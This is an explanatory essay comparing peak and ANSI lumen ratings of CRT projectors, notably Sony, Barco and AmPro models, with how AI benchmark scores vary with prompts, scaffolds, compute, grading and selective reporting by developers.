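# Peak figures and standardised averages: what the ANSI lumen procedure suggests for reporting AI evaluation results

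## How projector brightness and AI ability are turned into numbers

The Sony VPH-G70Q is a video projector that forms its picture with three cathode-ray tubes. Sony's specification sheet, *VPH-G70Q/G70QM*, lists two brightness ratings for it, 1,200 lumens and 200 lumens. The 1,200-lumen figure is a peak rating, measured from a small white patch on an otherwise dark screen. The 200-lumen figure follows an American National Standards Institute (ANSI) procedure, in which the tester turns the whole screen white and averages nine readings. If the box has room for only one figure, the seller's choice changes the projector's apparent brightness by a factor of six.

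Developers of AI models face a similar choice. A company that releases a model usually publishes a table of its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Each score depends partly on the model and partly on the test setup. Should a seller publish the highest figure the product reached under some setup, or the figure that a common procedure gives? If there is a good answer for projectors, does it also apply to AI?

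### Lumens and lux

The lumen is the unit of luminous flux, the total visible light that a source gives out. The lux is the unit of illuminance, the light that lands on a surface, and equals one lumen per square metre. If a projector casts 1,000 lumens evenly over one square metre, the illuminance is 1,000 lux. If it spreads the same light evenly over ten square metres, the illuminance drops to 100 lux, so the picture is a tenth as bright although the projector's output hasn't changed.

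To rate a projector, a tester runs this calculation backwards, measuring lux at one spot on the screen with a light meter and multiplying by the area of the image. A reading of 100 lux over ten square metres gives 1,000 lumens. This works only if the spot is typical of the picture. If the centre reads 150 lux but the average is 100, a tester who measures only the centre will report 1,500 lumens for a projector that produces 1,000. The result also depends on the test picture. A cathode-ray projector can make a small patch brighter than a full white screen, so multiplying the patch reading by the whole area gives more lumens than the projector can produce at once.

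### The steps behind a benchmark score

An AI score has no physical unit, and it depends on more human decisions than a brightness figure does. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance on the subject in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* (2026) uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the full set of procedures in a test: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the outputs.

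The tester chooses a question set and then decides whether to run all of it. Technical trouble sometimes forces the tester to leave questions out. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, gives an example. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, because of trouble with the infrastructure. Leaving out 23 problems makes a small difference to the score. A model that solved 300 problems would score 62.9% out of 477 and 60% out of 500.

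The prompt comes next. It is the text that surrounds each question and tells the model how to answer. Epoch AI found a different prompt in each of four widely used software packages for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The packages' default "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions.

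Other prompt choices can matter far more. Some prompts include a few worked examples, and the order of those examples can affect the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) put the same five examples in five different orders before 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 35.8% with one order and 69.8% with another. Because this was a single sweep on one small model, it shows that a 34-point swing can happen but gives little evidence of how often one does.

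A model can answer a simple question from a prompt alone, but for a task such as repairing a program it also needs a scaffold, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions during the test. The scaffold determines, for example, whether the model can search files with a special tool or must type commands one at a time. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reconstructs the pairs of model and scaffold behind the public SWE-bench leaderboard. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst results was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 problems. The scaffold does not explain all of this variation, since repeat entries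 of the same pair on different dates also differed, by a median of 5.4 points.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a newer result that seems to point the other way. The trial tested three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, under one locked protocol. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, against 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. A small share of variance can still correspond to a large gap in scores. When a model solves about half its tasks, a 15-point gap between two scaffolds would account for only about 2% of the variance, because each run either succeeds or fails and results therefore vary widely under any scaffold. Even so, 0.3% suggests that scaffolds typically differ by a few points at most, and the largest difference in the trial, for a model called Inkling, was 5.8 to 7.5 points. Most likely, competent general-purpose scaffolds now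 give similar results, while the leaderboard mixes good scaffolds with poor ones over a longer period.

In an extreme case, the scaffold can produce nearly the whole score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines a test in which agents fetch data from a deliberately unreliable source. The scaffold itself retried failed requests, removed duplicate rows and submitted the result. A rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, and the leading AI agents scored 97.5.

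The tester also sets the test-time compute, which is the computation a model spends on answering. One way to set it is to limit the length of the output, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. With a limit of eight tokens the model scored 0.08%, because every answer was cut off. At 256 tokens it scored 51.55%, and more than half of the answers still hit the limit. At 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%, and a fourfold increase beyond that gained nothing. On harder subjects, scores may level off only at much higher limits. Many recent models also have a "reasoning effort" setting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to report it beside the score, since higher effort generally improves results, especially in fields such as advanced mathematics,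 but at a higher cost.

Some of the conditions are easy to overlook because they concern only the computing setup. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, did not match the official leaderboard. Its system shut down any test environment the moment it exceeded its allotted resources, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The interface used to reach the model can also affect the score. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one.

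A model's score also depends on the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. Suppose a model tries one question five times, gets it right twice and gives three different wrong answers. Its average on that question is 40%. Under pass@k, which credits a task if at least one of k attempts succeeds, the model has solved it. It has also solved it under majority vote, which grades only the most common answer, but it would have failed if the three wrong answers had been the same. All three rules are legitimate. The average measures how often the model is right, pass@k measures whether it can be right at all, and majority vote measures whether the right answer is its most common one.

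The last step is grading. A person can see that "$18" and "18.0" are the same answer, but a program needs a rule for finding the answer in the text. Verma graded one saved set of GSM8K solutions with three different rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" and for equations, gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up a figure from the middle of the working. After grading, the tester divides the number of correct answers by the number of questions, 1,192 by 1,319 in the best case, to get a percentage.

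### Three meanings of "favourable"

People who complain that a published figure flatters a product can have quite different things in mind.

They may mean favourable conditions, where the tester arranged the test so that the product would do well. Examples are the white patch on a dark screen and a scaffold that a developer has tuned for one model. The result can be accurate for those conditions, and anyone who reproduces them should get it again. The practice is not always suspect because, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out, testing a model with an unsuitable prompt gives little information about what it could do with a better one.

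They may instead mean favourable selection, in which the developer had several results and published the best. Every published score could then come from ordinary conditions, but leaving out the weaker ones would still make the model look better. *GardenBench* (2026) argues that model providers can publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave weaker results undisclosed. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the team behind the company's Llama 4 "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", a remark quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

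However, a missing score is weak evidence of selective reporting. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published MMLU score. The strongest models now all score so high on MMLU that it hardly distinguishes them, which is reason enough to drop it, though cost or positioning could also be reasons.

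It is unclear how common selective reporting is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares estimates of model ability from two groups of benchmarks, those on which at least one leading lab had published a result and those on which none had. If labs were training for the publicised tests or reporting them strategically, the first group should give higher estimates. The paper found no statistically significant evidence of this. That is mildly reassuring, but a benchmark counts as publicised if any one lab reported it, so a company that left out its own worst score would be hard to detect. Epoch AI also found that most developers' own GPQA scores agree closely with its independent runs. This is evidence against inflated scores on that benchmark, but it doesn't show which other benchmarks developers left out.

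A third complaint concerns extension, which means treating a result as covering more than anyone measured. Multiplying the brightness of a small patch by the area of the whole screen is a simple example. With AI, people usually extend a score to an ability, from "90% on these mathematics problems" to "good at mathematics". Some extension is unavoidable, since hardly anyone cares about the 1,319 problems for their own sake, but it can be done carefully. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a statistical method for estimating "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy across the wider population of questions that a benchmark samples, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. It would be careless to take the 97.5 from the data-fetching test described above to mean that almost all the data were correct. The test's grading program checked the form of each submission and the agent's own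 report on its work, but never compared the submitted values with the true ones.

A single figure can be favourable in more than one of these ways. The 1,200-lumen figure for the VPH-G70Q combines favourable conditions with extension. Sony's sheet also gives the lower figures, so Sony did not add selection, but a shop that copied only the 1,200 into an advertisement would. Each problem needs a different remedy. Fixing the test conditions does not stop a developer from choosing among twenty benchmarks, and disclosing every score does not make any of them a good guide to work outside the test.

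### Who reads the figures

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of AI evaluation reports. These buyers need a figure that predicts what the product will do for them. Just as a projector's figure should predict how a full picture will look in an ordinary meeting room, an AI model's figure should predict how the model will perform with the tools, reasoning effort and provider the buyer will pay for. The provider matters because the same open model can perform noticeably worse on one company's servers than on another's.

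Investors, by contrast, presumably want to know whether the developer they fund is ahead of its competitors and by how much. They cannot judge this from a score obtained under conditions that only one company used, and few of them can rerun the test. They depend on comparable figures more than anyone, and on some indication of what each score cost to reach.

Researchers also need comparable results and enough detail to repeat the work, and the right test conditions depend on the study's purpose. Epoch AI considers a standardised scaffold usually enough for comparing models. It recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do, although this makes the results somewhat less reproducible.

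Regulators use scores partly to judge how dangerous a model is. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, these mean that the test measured what it was meant to measure, that the result holds outside the test, and that someone else could obtain it again. For a regulator who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a score that is too low is as worrying as one that is too high, because a clumsy prompt or a tight output limit can hide an ability that a determined user would find. Projector ratings have no real equivalent of this problem, since a projector that is brighter than its label harms nobody.

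## How a CRT projector was rated at both 1200 and 200 lumens

A cathode-ray tube (CRT) makes light by firing a beam of electrons at a coating of phosphor, which glows where the beam lands. The beam sweeps over the coating line by line, and a stronger current makes the phosphor glow brighter. The projector has three tubes, one each for the red, green and blue parts of the picture.

The beam needs a high current only while it crosses a bright part of the picture. If a white patch fills a tenth of the picture and the rest is black, the tube runs at high current for about a tenth of the time. A completely white picture as bright as that patch would need the high current all the time, so the average current would be roughly ten times as high, which could damage the tube. Sony therefore built a circuit called an Automatic Brightness Limiter into the VPH-G70Q. When too much of the picture is white,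 it cuts the beam current to a safe level, which dims the picture.

The effect is large enough to cause trouble when several projectors share one picture. If only one projector's limiter cut in, its part of the picture would turn darker than the rest, so Sony provided a link that makes all the projectors dim together.

A rough model shows how the limiter leads to two ratings. It assumes that light is proportional to current and that the limiter caps only the average current. Sony's brochure rates the VPH-G70Q at 1,200 lumens for "peak white" and 320 lumens for "all white". On those figures, the projector could hold its peak brightness over a white area covering up to 320/1,200, or about 27%, of the picture, and would have to dim a larger one. Real tubes don't follow this model exactly, but the limiter should not dim a white patch that covers well under a quarter of the screen.

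### What Barco's peak figure measures

The Belgian manufacturer Barco stated the size of its white patch, so a reader can work backwards from its peak rating. Its brochure for the Graphics 808s lists 1,250 lumens at 10% white, meaning that the patch filled a tenth of the screen. On a screen of 4 square metres, that rating would imply a reading of about 312 lux in the patch.

But the patch would cover only 0.4 square metres, so it would receive 125 lumens. The rating also includes 1,125 lumens for the dark nine-tenths of the screen, as if the projector could have lit the whole screen as brightly as the patch. The projector never emitted that light, and its much lower ANSI ratings indicate that it could not have.

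Barco rates the same projector at 210 ANSI lumens in its normal mode. Spread over the same 4 square metres, that gives an average of about 52 lux, so switching from a white screen to a small patch raises the meter reading about sixfold. The total light falls from 210 lumens to 125, which is the figure a tester would get by multiplying the patch reading by the patch's area. The reading is accurate for the bright patch, and the inflation comes entirely from applying it to the whole screen.

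No fixed factor converts one rating into the other, because the ratio between them varies with the projector's mode and lens. The 808s is rated at 180 ANSI lumens in economy mode and 250 in boost mode. Barco gives the same figures for another model, the BarcoReality 908. With an optional lens, the 908 is rated at 1,100 lumens at 10% white and at 120, 150 or 180 ANSI lumens, depending on the mode. That lens lowers the peak rating by 12% but the normal-mode ANSI rating by 29%. The peak figure is between five and nine times the ANSI figure, depending on the lens and mode, though Barco lists only one peak figure per lens and doesn't state which mode it belongs to.

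In *Peak vs ANSI Lumens*, a thread on a forum for CRT enthusiasts, Melas (2008) asked how to convert 1,100 peak lumens to ANSI lumens. Other owners replied that there was no formula, because there was no standard for peak lumens. They wrote that a manufacturer could use a white patch covering 5%, 10% or 20% of the screen, and generally drove the projector in what one of them called "fry the tubes" mode. These are hobbyists' recollections, but they are consistent with the gaps in the manufacturers' documents. Barco at least states the size of its patch, while Sony's brochure gives neither the patch size nor the settings for its peak figure.

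### Sony's four figures

The 1997 Sony brochure lists two ANSI ratings for the VPH-G70Q as well as the peak and all-white ones. The projector produces 240 ANSI lumens when the beam draws 110,000 lines a second and 200 when it draws 15,000. The higher rate suits very detailed computer graphics, and the lower one is roughly the rate of ordinary television at the time. Both ANSI figures are for a white of 6,500 kelvin, the usual reference for neutral white in video.

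The rating falls from 1,200 lumens to 200 in two steps. Filling the screen with white lowers it to 320, which divides the rating by 3.75 and accounts for 880 of the 1,000 lumens lost. Moving from "all white" to the lower ANSI figure divides it by another 1.6, for a total factor of six. With the higher ANSI figure, the second step divides it by 1.33 and the total factor is five.

The limiter accounts for the first step, but the brochure does not explain the second. The ANSI procedure averages nine readings and requires the tester to keep the palest greys distinguishable from white, and either requirement could lower the result. Colour may matter too. Greg Rogers, who reviewed projectors in 1999 for the home-theatre magazine The Perfect Vision, noted that the blue phosphor begins to saturate at high output, so extra current adds less and less light. (Manual-collecting websites now host the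 issue as *Sony G90 User Manual*, although Sony did not write it.) A tester who has to keep white neutral must stop raising red and green once blue can no longer match them. If Sony measured its 320 lumens without that restriction, that would explain some of the difference, but the brochure gives no colour temperature for the figure.

Saturation might also explain why the ANSI rating depends on the scan rate. Sony's own figures differ by 20% between two signals under the same standard. At 15,000 lines a second and 60 sweeps a second, the beam draws about 250 lines in each sweep. At 110,000 lines and 50 sweeps, it draws about 2,200. With few lines, the beam concentrates its current on narrow strips of phosphor with gaps between them, and those strips saturate sooner. Rogers similarly said that line triplers, which add lines to a video signal, let the blue tube give more light before it saturates.

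Sony's larger VPH-G90U, usually called the G90, has the same two steps, but in different proportions. The ratios in the table use the highest and lowest ANSI figures for each projector.

| Projector | Peak lumens | Full white | ANSI lumens | Peak ÷ ANSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony VPH-G70Q | 1,200 | 320 | 200 or 240 | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| Sony G90 | 1,300 | 500 | 350 | 3.7 |
| Runco DTV-930 | 1,100 | not given | 225 | 4.9 |
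| Barco Graphics 808s | 1,250 | not given | 180 to 250 | 5.0 to 6.9 |

When Rogers tested the G90 for The Perfect Vision, the brightness fell by only 2% between a small white window and a full white screen, although the ratings of 1,300 and 500 lumens imply a fall of 62%. This is probably because he had set the projector for accurate colour at a moderate brightness, since he could later raise the light output from 7.75 foot-lamberts, the American unit he used, to more than 14. If the white level is low enough, even a full white screen draws too little current to trigger the limiter, so the window and the full screen are equally bright. The large gap between the ratings would then appear only when someone drives the projector much harder than Rogers did.

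In his review of the Runco, Rogers set the white level on an 89-inch-wide screen to the equivalent of about 83 lux, which he judged to be about the reasonable limit for good colour. If the screen had the usual widescreen shape, its area was 2.9 square metres, so 83 lux comes to about 240 lumens. That is close to the projector's ANSI rating of 225 and less than a quarter of its peak rating of 1,100. Rogers wrote that the projector could go brighter, but that its colour accuracy would suffer.

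### The argument for peak ratings

There was still a serious argument for peak ratings. Most scenes in films and television programmes are fairly dark on average, with a few bright areas such as a lamp, a window or a face in sunlight, and a CRT projector can put extra current into those areas. Alen Koebel, who reported on the 1999 Infocomm trade show for The Perfect Vision, wrote that this makes video look brighter than a buyer would expect from the ANSI figure. Rogers agreed in his Perfect Vision review of the Runco, writing that the peak figure better described video and the ANSI figure better described computer graphics. A spreadsheet or a page of text is mostly white, much like the ANSI test picture.

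This is a good reason to think that the ANSI figure understates how bright a CRT projector looks with a film, but it does much less to justify printing 1,200 lumens, because buyers will compare that number with the ratings of other kinds of projector. By 1999 the main rivals were liquid-crystal (LCD) projectors, which shine a lamp through a panel of tiny shutters, and Digital Light Processing (DLP) projectors, which shine one onto a chip of tiny mirrors. Neither has a limited beam current to spread across the picture, so a small white area is about as bright as a large one. If peak lumens were the fair measure for video, a CRT projector rated at 1,200 peak lumens should look at least as bright with a film as an LCD projector rated at 1,000 ANSI lumens.

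Right after making the case for the peak rating, Koebel conceded that an LCD or DLP projector rated at 1,000 ANSI lumens looks brighter on video than a typical CRT projector with 9-inch tubes, the largest size in common use. The G90 has 9-inch tubes and a peak rating of 1,300 lumens. Koebel was giving his impression, without measurements, and he thought CRT projection was near the end of its life. But he was judging the projectors on video, the kind of picture that suits CRTs best. The right rating for a CRT projector's brightness on video seems to lie between its two published figures.

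The 2008 forum thread contains a small test of this idea. One participant asked how a Sony 1271, rated at 650 peak lumens and 200 at full white, would compare with an NEC projector rated at 1,200 and 230. Based on the peak figures, the Sony should be 54% as bright as the NEC; based on the full-white figures, 87%. One owner answered that the NEC looked almost twice as bright. Another, who had moved from a 1271 to a VPH-G70Q, estimated that the older projector was 70% to 80% as bright as the newer ones when set up for actual use. The first owner then recalled a similar change of projector and raised his estimate for the Sony from about half as bright to perhaps three quarters. Memories of projectors with worn tubes are poor data, and perceived brightness is not proportional to the amount of light. Still, the final estimates fell between the two predictions, somewhat closer to the full-white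 one.

The thread also raises the objection that the advantage credited to peak brightness may come from CRT projectors' very deep blacks, which make stars in a night sky stand out. One owner argued that a projector of 2,000 ANSI lumens with a greyish black would look washed out in the same scene, so neither kind of lumen figure would reflect this advantage. Anyone who bought a CRT projector on its peak rating would also notice the missing light in films with long bright scenes. The owners named *Fargo* and *Ice Age*, in which a CRT projector turns sunlit snow a dingy grey.

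### Two ratings in print

The American standard for ANSI lumens, IT7.215, dates from 1992. Sony printed a peak figure beside an ANSI rating in 1997, and Runco did the same in 1999. The standard gave buyers a common number, but the older peak figures continued to appear on specification sheets.

It may have changed which number came first, though. In the descriptive text of the VPH-G70Q brochure, Sony advertises a "high brightness of 240 ANSI lumen" and lists the 1,200 figure in the table at the back. Widescreen Review's *Sony Launches High-End CRT Projector* (1999) likewise gives 350 ANSI lumens for the G90 in its opening description, with no peak figure. By then CRT projectors had to compete with LCD and DLP projectors advertised by their ANSI ratings, which presumably made the peak figure less useful in an advertisement. For the VPH-G70Q, Sony still advertised the higher of its two ANSI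 results, the 240 lumens measured with detailed computer graphics rather than the 200 for an ordinary television signal.

A reader who sees both ratings can check whether they are plausible together. At Infocomm, Chromalux claimed 1,100 peak lumens and 800 ANSI lumens for a projector with 7-inch tubes. The peak figure is ordinary, but the peak-to-ANSI ratio of 1.4 is far below that of any projector in the table. Koebel wrote that 800 ANSI lumens would be astounding from any CRT projector, and he could not confirm the claim because the company did not have the machine running at the show.

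## The ANSI procedure step by step

The term "ANSI lumens" comes from ANSI's *Audiovisual Systems* (1992), standard IT7.215 for data projectors. The tester prepares the room, adjusts the projector, fills the screen with white, takes nine readings, averages them and multiplies the average by the area of the picture. Most of these steps rule out a way to raise the number without improving the picture, and a few guard against plain mistakes.

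### Preparing the room

The test takes place at 25 °C. A projector's output can drift as it heats up, so the tester must let it settle. *Optical Measurement Procedure*, an appendix to a projector manual that follows the 1997 version of the standard, specifies at least five minutes, with no further adjustment before the readings.

The room has to be dark because a light meter measures light from a ceiling lamp along with the projector's. If a projector puts 50 lux on the screen and the room adds another 50, the rating doubles. The manual allows less than 1 lux from other sources, which could add up to 2% to the rating of the 50-lux projector but only about 0.1% to that of a projector giving 800 lux. The manual also warns testers not to wear white when they measure contrast by hand, since their clothes reflect light.

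The manual also tells the tester to set the zoom lens to its widest position. Zoom lenses usually let the most light through at that setting, which favours the projector. This does little harm to comparisons as long as every manufacturer uses the same setting.

The tester points the meter at the projector, not at the screen, which keeps the screen from affecting the measurement, as the trade magazine TFWM explains in *What Is A Lumen?*. Some screens reflect most of their light towards the middle of the audience, so the picture looks brighter from there. The National Information Display Laboratory's *Evaluation of the AmPro 7400 CRT Light Valve Projector* (1998) reports that 815 lux from the projector reached the centre of the picture. A plain matt screen would have reflected that as about 76 foot-lamberts, but the laboratory's screen gave 97.6. A tester who worked from the reflected light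 without correcting for the screen would have overstated the light at that spot by 29%.

### Setting the contrast

Next, the tester adjusts the brightness control, which mainly sets the black level, and the contrast control, which mainly sets the white level. Turning up the contrast gives more light, but beyond some point the palest greys turn white and the picture loses detail, such as the faint grid lines of a spreadsheet. The 1992 procedure requires the contrast to be low enough that the tester can tell a block at 95% of peak white from blocks at 90% and 100% on a white field.

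Without this check, a manufacturer could rate a projector at a setting no customer would want to use. IEC's *Electronic projection* (2001), the later international standard for CRT and laser projectors, describes the resulting figures as "conservative in nature". According to its introduction, people can run a projector beyond its rating, but the picture will be worse, and how much worse is tolerable depends on the viewer and the room.

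The check depends on the tester's eyesight. In the NIST report *A Rational Methodology for Estimating the Luminous Flux Based upon Color Primaries*, Kelley, Lang and colleagues (2009) objected that the pattern in the then-current standard placed its dark grey blocks on a white background, whose glare scatters inside the eye and hides the dark steps, even for a young observer. A tester who can't see those steps might turn up the brightness control until they appear, which would add a little light to the whole picture.

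Kelley and colleagues replaced the white background with a mid-grey one and added scales of 32 grey steps. On most of the projectors they tested, they could see all 32 steps in a user-configured mode. In other modes, they often couldn't tell the palest steps apart. If the tester applies the contrast check strictly, it should keep those modes out of a rating.

### Nine readings from a white screen

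The tester now turns the whole screen white. For a CRT projector, this is the most important step because it makes the limiter cut the beam current. By Sony's figures for the VPH-G70Q, it accounts for most of the drop from 1,200 peak lumens to 200 ANSI lumens.

The tester divides the white picture into nine equal rectangles, three across and three down, and measures the illuminance at the centre of each. The rating is the average of the nine readings multiplied by the area of the picture:

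ANSI lumens = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E₉) ÷ 9 × A

Each E is a reading in lux and A is the area in square metres, so the result is in lumens. The size of the picture doesn't affect the rating, because doubling the area halves each reading.

Averaging stops a tester from rating the whole picture by its brightest spot. Testers used to do this before ANSI required nine zones, according to Corwin Hamm, a Barco manager interviewed in about 2008 for SVC Online's *With Projectors, What is Bright?*

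A simple model shows roughly how well nine points sample the whole picture. Suppose that the drop in brightness is proportional to the square of the distance from the centre, and that the corners receive 60% as much light as the centre. The true average is then 86.7% of the centre reading, and the nine-point average is 88.1%. The ANSI figure would be 1.7% too high, while a rating from the centre alone would be 15% too high. More readings would improve the estimate, but only slightly unless the light is very uneven.

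### The AmPro 7400 test

The National Information Display Laboratory published its readings for the AmPro 7400 projector, so readers can follow the whole calculation. The 7400's cathode-ray tubes write the picture onto a liquid-crystal layer, called a light valve, and a 1,500-watt xenon lamp supplies the projected light. An AmPro representative adjusted the projector until both the dark and the pale steps of a standard grey scale were distinguishable, and certified that it met the company's specifications.

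With a white picture of 2.31 square metres, the laboratory measured these values in lux:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 814 | 873 | 781 |
| Centre | 780 | 815 | 770 |
| Bottom | 814 | 830 | 751 |

The readings add up to 7,228, so the average is 803 lux. Multiplying by 2.31 gives about 1,855 lumens. The laboratory reported 1,857, because it used the area before rounding.

The laboratory took these nine readings on a grid from other display standards, with the outer points a tenth of the way in from the edges, so this is not strictly the ANSI result. It also measured at the ANSI positions and got 1,861 lumens, but did not list the individual readings. The exact position of the points changed the result by about 0.2% on this projector.

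A tester who used only the brightest reading, 873 lux, would have reported about 2,017 lumens, 9% more than the average gives. Using only the centre reading would have given 1,883 lumens, close to the full procedure's result. The white field made even less difference than the averaging. When the laboratory replaced five white patches covering 11% of the screen with a completely white screen, the brightness at the centre dropped by only 3%, because the lamp's output is the same whatever the picture contains. The Sony's peak rating, by contrast, is six times its ANSI rating, mainly because of the white field.

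The choice of input signal made a larger difference to the AmPro than either of these. The readings above are for a picture of 2,000 by 1,340 pixels. With a signal of 1,280 by 1,024 pixels, the picture was just as tall but narrower, and the output fell 12%, to 1,642 lumens. Presumably the narrower picture left part of the light valve unused. Both figures are correct, but readers can compare them with another projector's rating only if they know which signal the tester used.

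None of this comes close to explaining AmPro's advertised figure. The laboratory's specification sheet lists 1,861 ANSI lumens as "Measured" and 4,000 as "Advertised", so the laboratory treated 4,000 as a claim about ANSI lumens. But the sheet does not quote AmPro, which may have advertised plain "lumens". Either way, the projector gave less than half the advertised light, after AmPro's own representative had set it up.

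A small white patch cannot account for the gap, because it would add only about 3%. The laboratory offered no explanation, but an ageing lamp might be part of the reason. Another possibility is the practice TFWM complained about, in which some manufacturers published figures that depended on special lamps or lenses ordinary customers couldn't get. AmPro did not overstate every figure, since the laboratory measured a contrast ratio of 165 to 1, higher than the advertised 150 to 1. AmPro advertised the figure of 4,000 even though a standard procedure existed, but the procedure gave an outside laboratory an agreed way to check it.

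### Reporting the brightest and dimmest zones

An average of nine readings can hide large differences between them. A projector with a bright centre and dim edges can have the same ANSI rating as one that lights the screen evenly, although the second is much better for reading a page of text.

The ANSI grid has thirteen points. The extra four lie close to the corners, and IEC places them a tenth of the way from the corner to the centre of the picture. On the AmPro's larger picture, that is about 11 centimetres in from each corner. The tester leaves these four readings out of the average but uses all thirteen to find the brightest and dimmest zones, then reports how far each lies above or below the average. For the AmPro, the brightest zone was 7.4% above and the dimmest 7.6% below. With an average of about 805 lux, the readings ranged from roughly 744 to 865.

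In the model with corners at 60%, the dimmest of the nine main readings is only 7% below the average, while a reading at one of the extra corner points is 23% below. Without the corner readings, a report would leave out most of the unevenness.

Hamm told SVC Online that nine zones were fairer than the brightest spot but still didn't quite capture uniformity, which the article calls a more useful measure of quality. This is a fair complaint about the single number. The full specification sheet did include the spread, at least in the 1996 draft revision that the laboratory followed, but a buyer who saw only "1,861 ANSI lumens" would not know it. Barco's answer was to quote "center lumens" as well, arguing that people watching video look mostly at the middle of the screen. That second figure helps some buyers, but it also gives sellers another number they can choose to put first.

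Even the full spread describes only the light that leaves the projector. In the AmPro test, the light reaching the screen varied by 14%, but the brightness seen from the viewing position varied by 43%, because the screen's edges reflected less light towards the viewer. Excluding the screen makes projectors easier to compare but leaves out part of what the audience sees.

### What the standard left open

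The most serious omission was that the procedure did not specify the colour of white. The lumen weights light by the sensitivity of the human eye, which is greatest for green. In one test, the AmPro produced 89 foot-lamberts for white, of which green alone could supply 67 and blue less than 8. If a projector has more green than a neutral white needs, the tester can leave the surplus in and get a higher rating with a tinted white. If a projector with the AmPro's proportions had to lose a fifth of its green to look neutral, its rating would fall by about 15%.

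Vidikron, a maker of home-theatre projectors, explained in one of its manuals that testers can measure ANSI lumens with white at 9,000 to 13,000 kelvin, which is bluish, whereas the standard for video is 6,500 kelvin. The company gave a separate figure for a projector calibrated to 6,500 kelvin and used for at least 150 hours. It still printed the usual ANSI figure so that customers could compare it with other manufacturers' brochures. If it had published only the calibrated figure, its projectors would have looked dimmer than those of competitors that published the ANSI figure.

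*Optical Measurement Procedure* asks for the "standard color temperature setting", but that does little to help if each manufacturer decides what its standard setting is. The AmPro's specification sheet lists the colour temperature of white, which the laboratory measured as 7,010 kelvin. The 1996 draft therefore let readers find out the colour temperature, but ratings taken at different colour temperatures were still not comparable. A benchmark that fixes the questions but lets each AI developer choose the reasoning effort has much the same problem.

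Leaving the white point unspecified can shift an ANSI rating enough to reverse the order of two similar projectors, but it is unlikely to make a 200-lumen projector look like a 1,200-lumen one, as a small white patch can. Display Daily's *Is There a New Number for Projector Performance?* recalls the display expert Fred Kahn's remark that an ANSI figure without a specified white point "has no value", which is too strong. The unspecified white point became a bigger problem with later projectors that added a separate white segment to boost the reading.

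Kelley and colleagues also found that the standard they worked from did not specify how accurately the tester must place and calibrate the meter, how to calculate the area of a picture that isn't a perfect rectangle, or how well the meter must handle light arriving at an angle. Slanting light spreads over a larger surface, so a correct meter gives a lower reading, in proportion to the cosine of the angle.

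The area is the easiest of these to get wrong. Suppose a projector tilts upwards and makes a picture 2 metres wide at one edge, 1.8 metres wide at the other and 1.2 metres high. Multiplying the larger width by the height gives 2.4 square metres, but the real area is 2.28, so the rating would be 5% too high. Kelley and colleagues instead calculated the area from the two diagonals:

A = ½ |pₓq_y − p_yqₓ|

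Here pₓ and p_y are the horizontal and vertical components of one diagonal, and qₓ and q_y are those of the other. The formula works for any four-sided picture without inward-pointing corners. In this example, the diagonals are (1.9, 1.2) and (−1.9, 1.2), and the formula gives the correct 2.28.

They also proposed limits for the other gaps. The meter must sit within a small circle around each point, with a diameter of 2.5% of the picture's shorter side. Its error for slanting light must not exceed 2%, and its calibration must be accurate to within 4%, at roughly 95% confidence. In their own laboratory, they put the uncertainty of the area at 0.82% and that of the correction for slanting light at 0.38%. Combined with a meter that only just meets the calibration limit, these give an overall uncertainty of about 4.4% at the same confidence level. Stray light and changes in the projector itself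 would add to this. Two projectors rated at 1,000 and 1,030 ANSI lumens are therefore equally bright for practical purposes, even when both manufacturers have followed the procedure.

### What the drafters wanted

The full white field sharply cut CRT manufacturers' peak ratings, but the available evidence does not indicate that it was aimed at them. TFWM blames a "great projector numbers game" in which every manufacturer wanted to outshine the others, and says that ANSI wanted to put everybody on one measuring system. It does not single out CRT projectors.

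The introduction to the 2001 international standard for CRT and laser projectors gives its aim as a "common, meaningful description" of performance. IEC's *Electronic projection* (2002), which covers projectors with a fixed number of pixels, such as LCD models, repeats the phrase in its introduction. Both are successors to the 1992 standard, so they are only indirect evidence of what its committee had in mind. But the title of the 1992 standard already refers to "data projection equipment" and "large screen data displays".

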